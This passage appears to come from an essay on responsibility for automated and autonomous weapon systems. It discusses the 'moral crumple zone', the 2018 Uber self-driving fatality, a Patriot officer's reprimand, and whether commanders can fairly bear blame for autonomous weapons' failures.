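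Adding a supervisor provides someone to hold responsible, but that person may have had too little control to deserve the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and a human operator can similarly absorb blame that would otherwise reach the company or institution that built the system. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly at fault, since she had apparently been looking at her phone, but Uber had given her a long, dull monitoring task of a kind that people do badly. The Army board that recommended reprimanding the Patriot officer after the F-18 loss may also have blamed someone with too little control.

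People who defend autonomous weapons reply that whoever decides to use the weapon can be held responsible. A commander who launches an anti-tank weapon beside a building site, knowing that it mistakes bulldozers for tanks, is responsible for the result. The commander's state also has to answer for violations of the law of war, whether or not a court can convict any individual. If a careful commander launches a well-tested weapon and it fails in a way nobody foresaw, there may be no one to punish, as with many accidents involving ordinary weapons.

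This reply works best if armies blame people in proportion to their control. Suppose the communications link, the display and the time available would let even an excellent supervisor stop only one wrong attack in five. Blaming that supervisor for the other four would be unfair. The officers who decided that this much supervision was enough had more control over those attacks. But those officers may also decide whom to investigate, and a supervisor's recorded approval makes the supervisor easy to blame.
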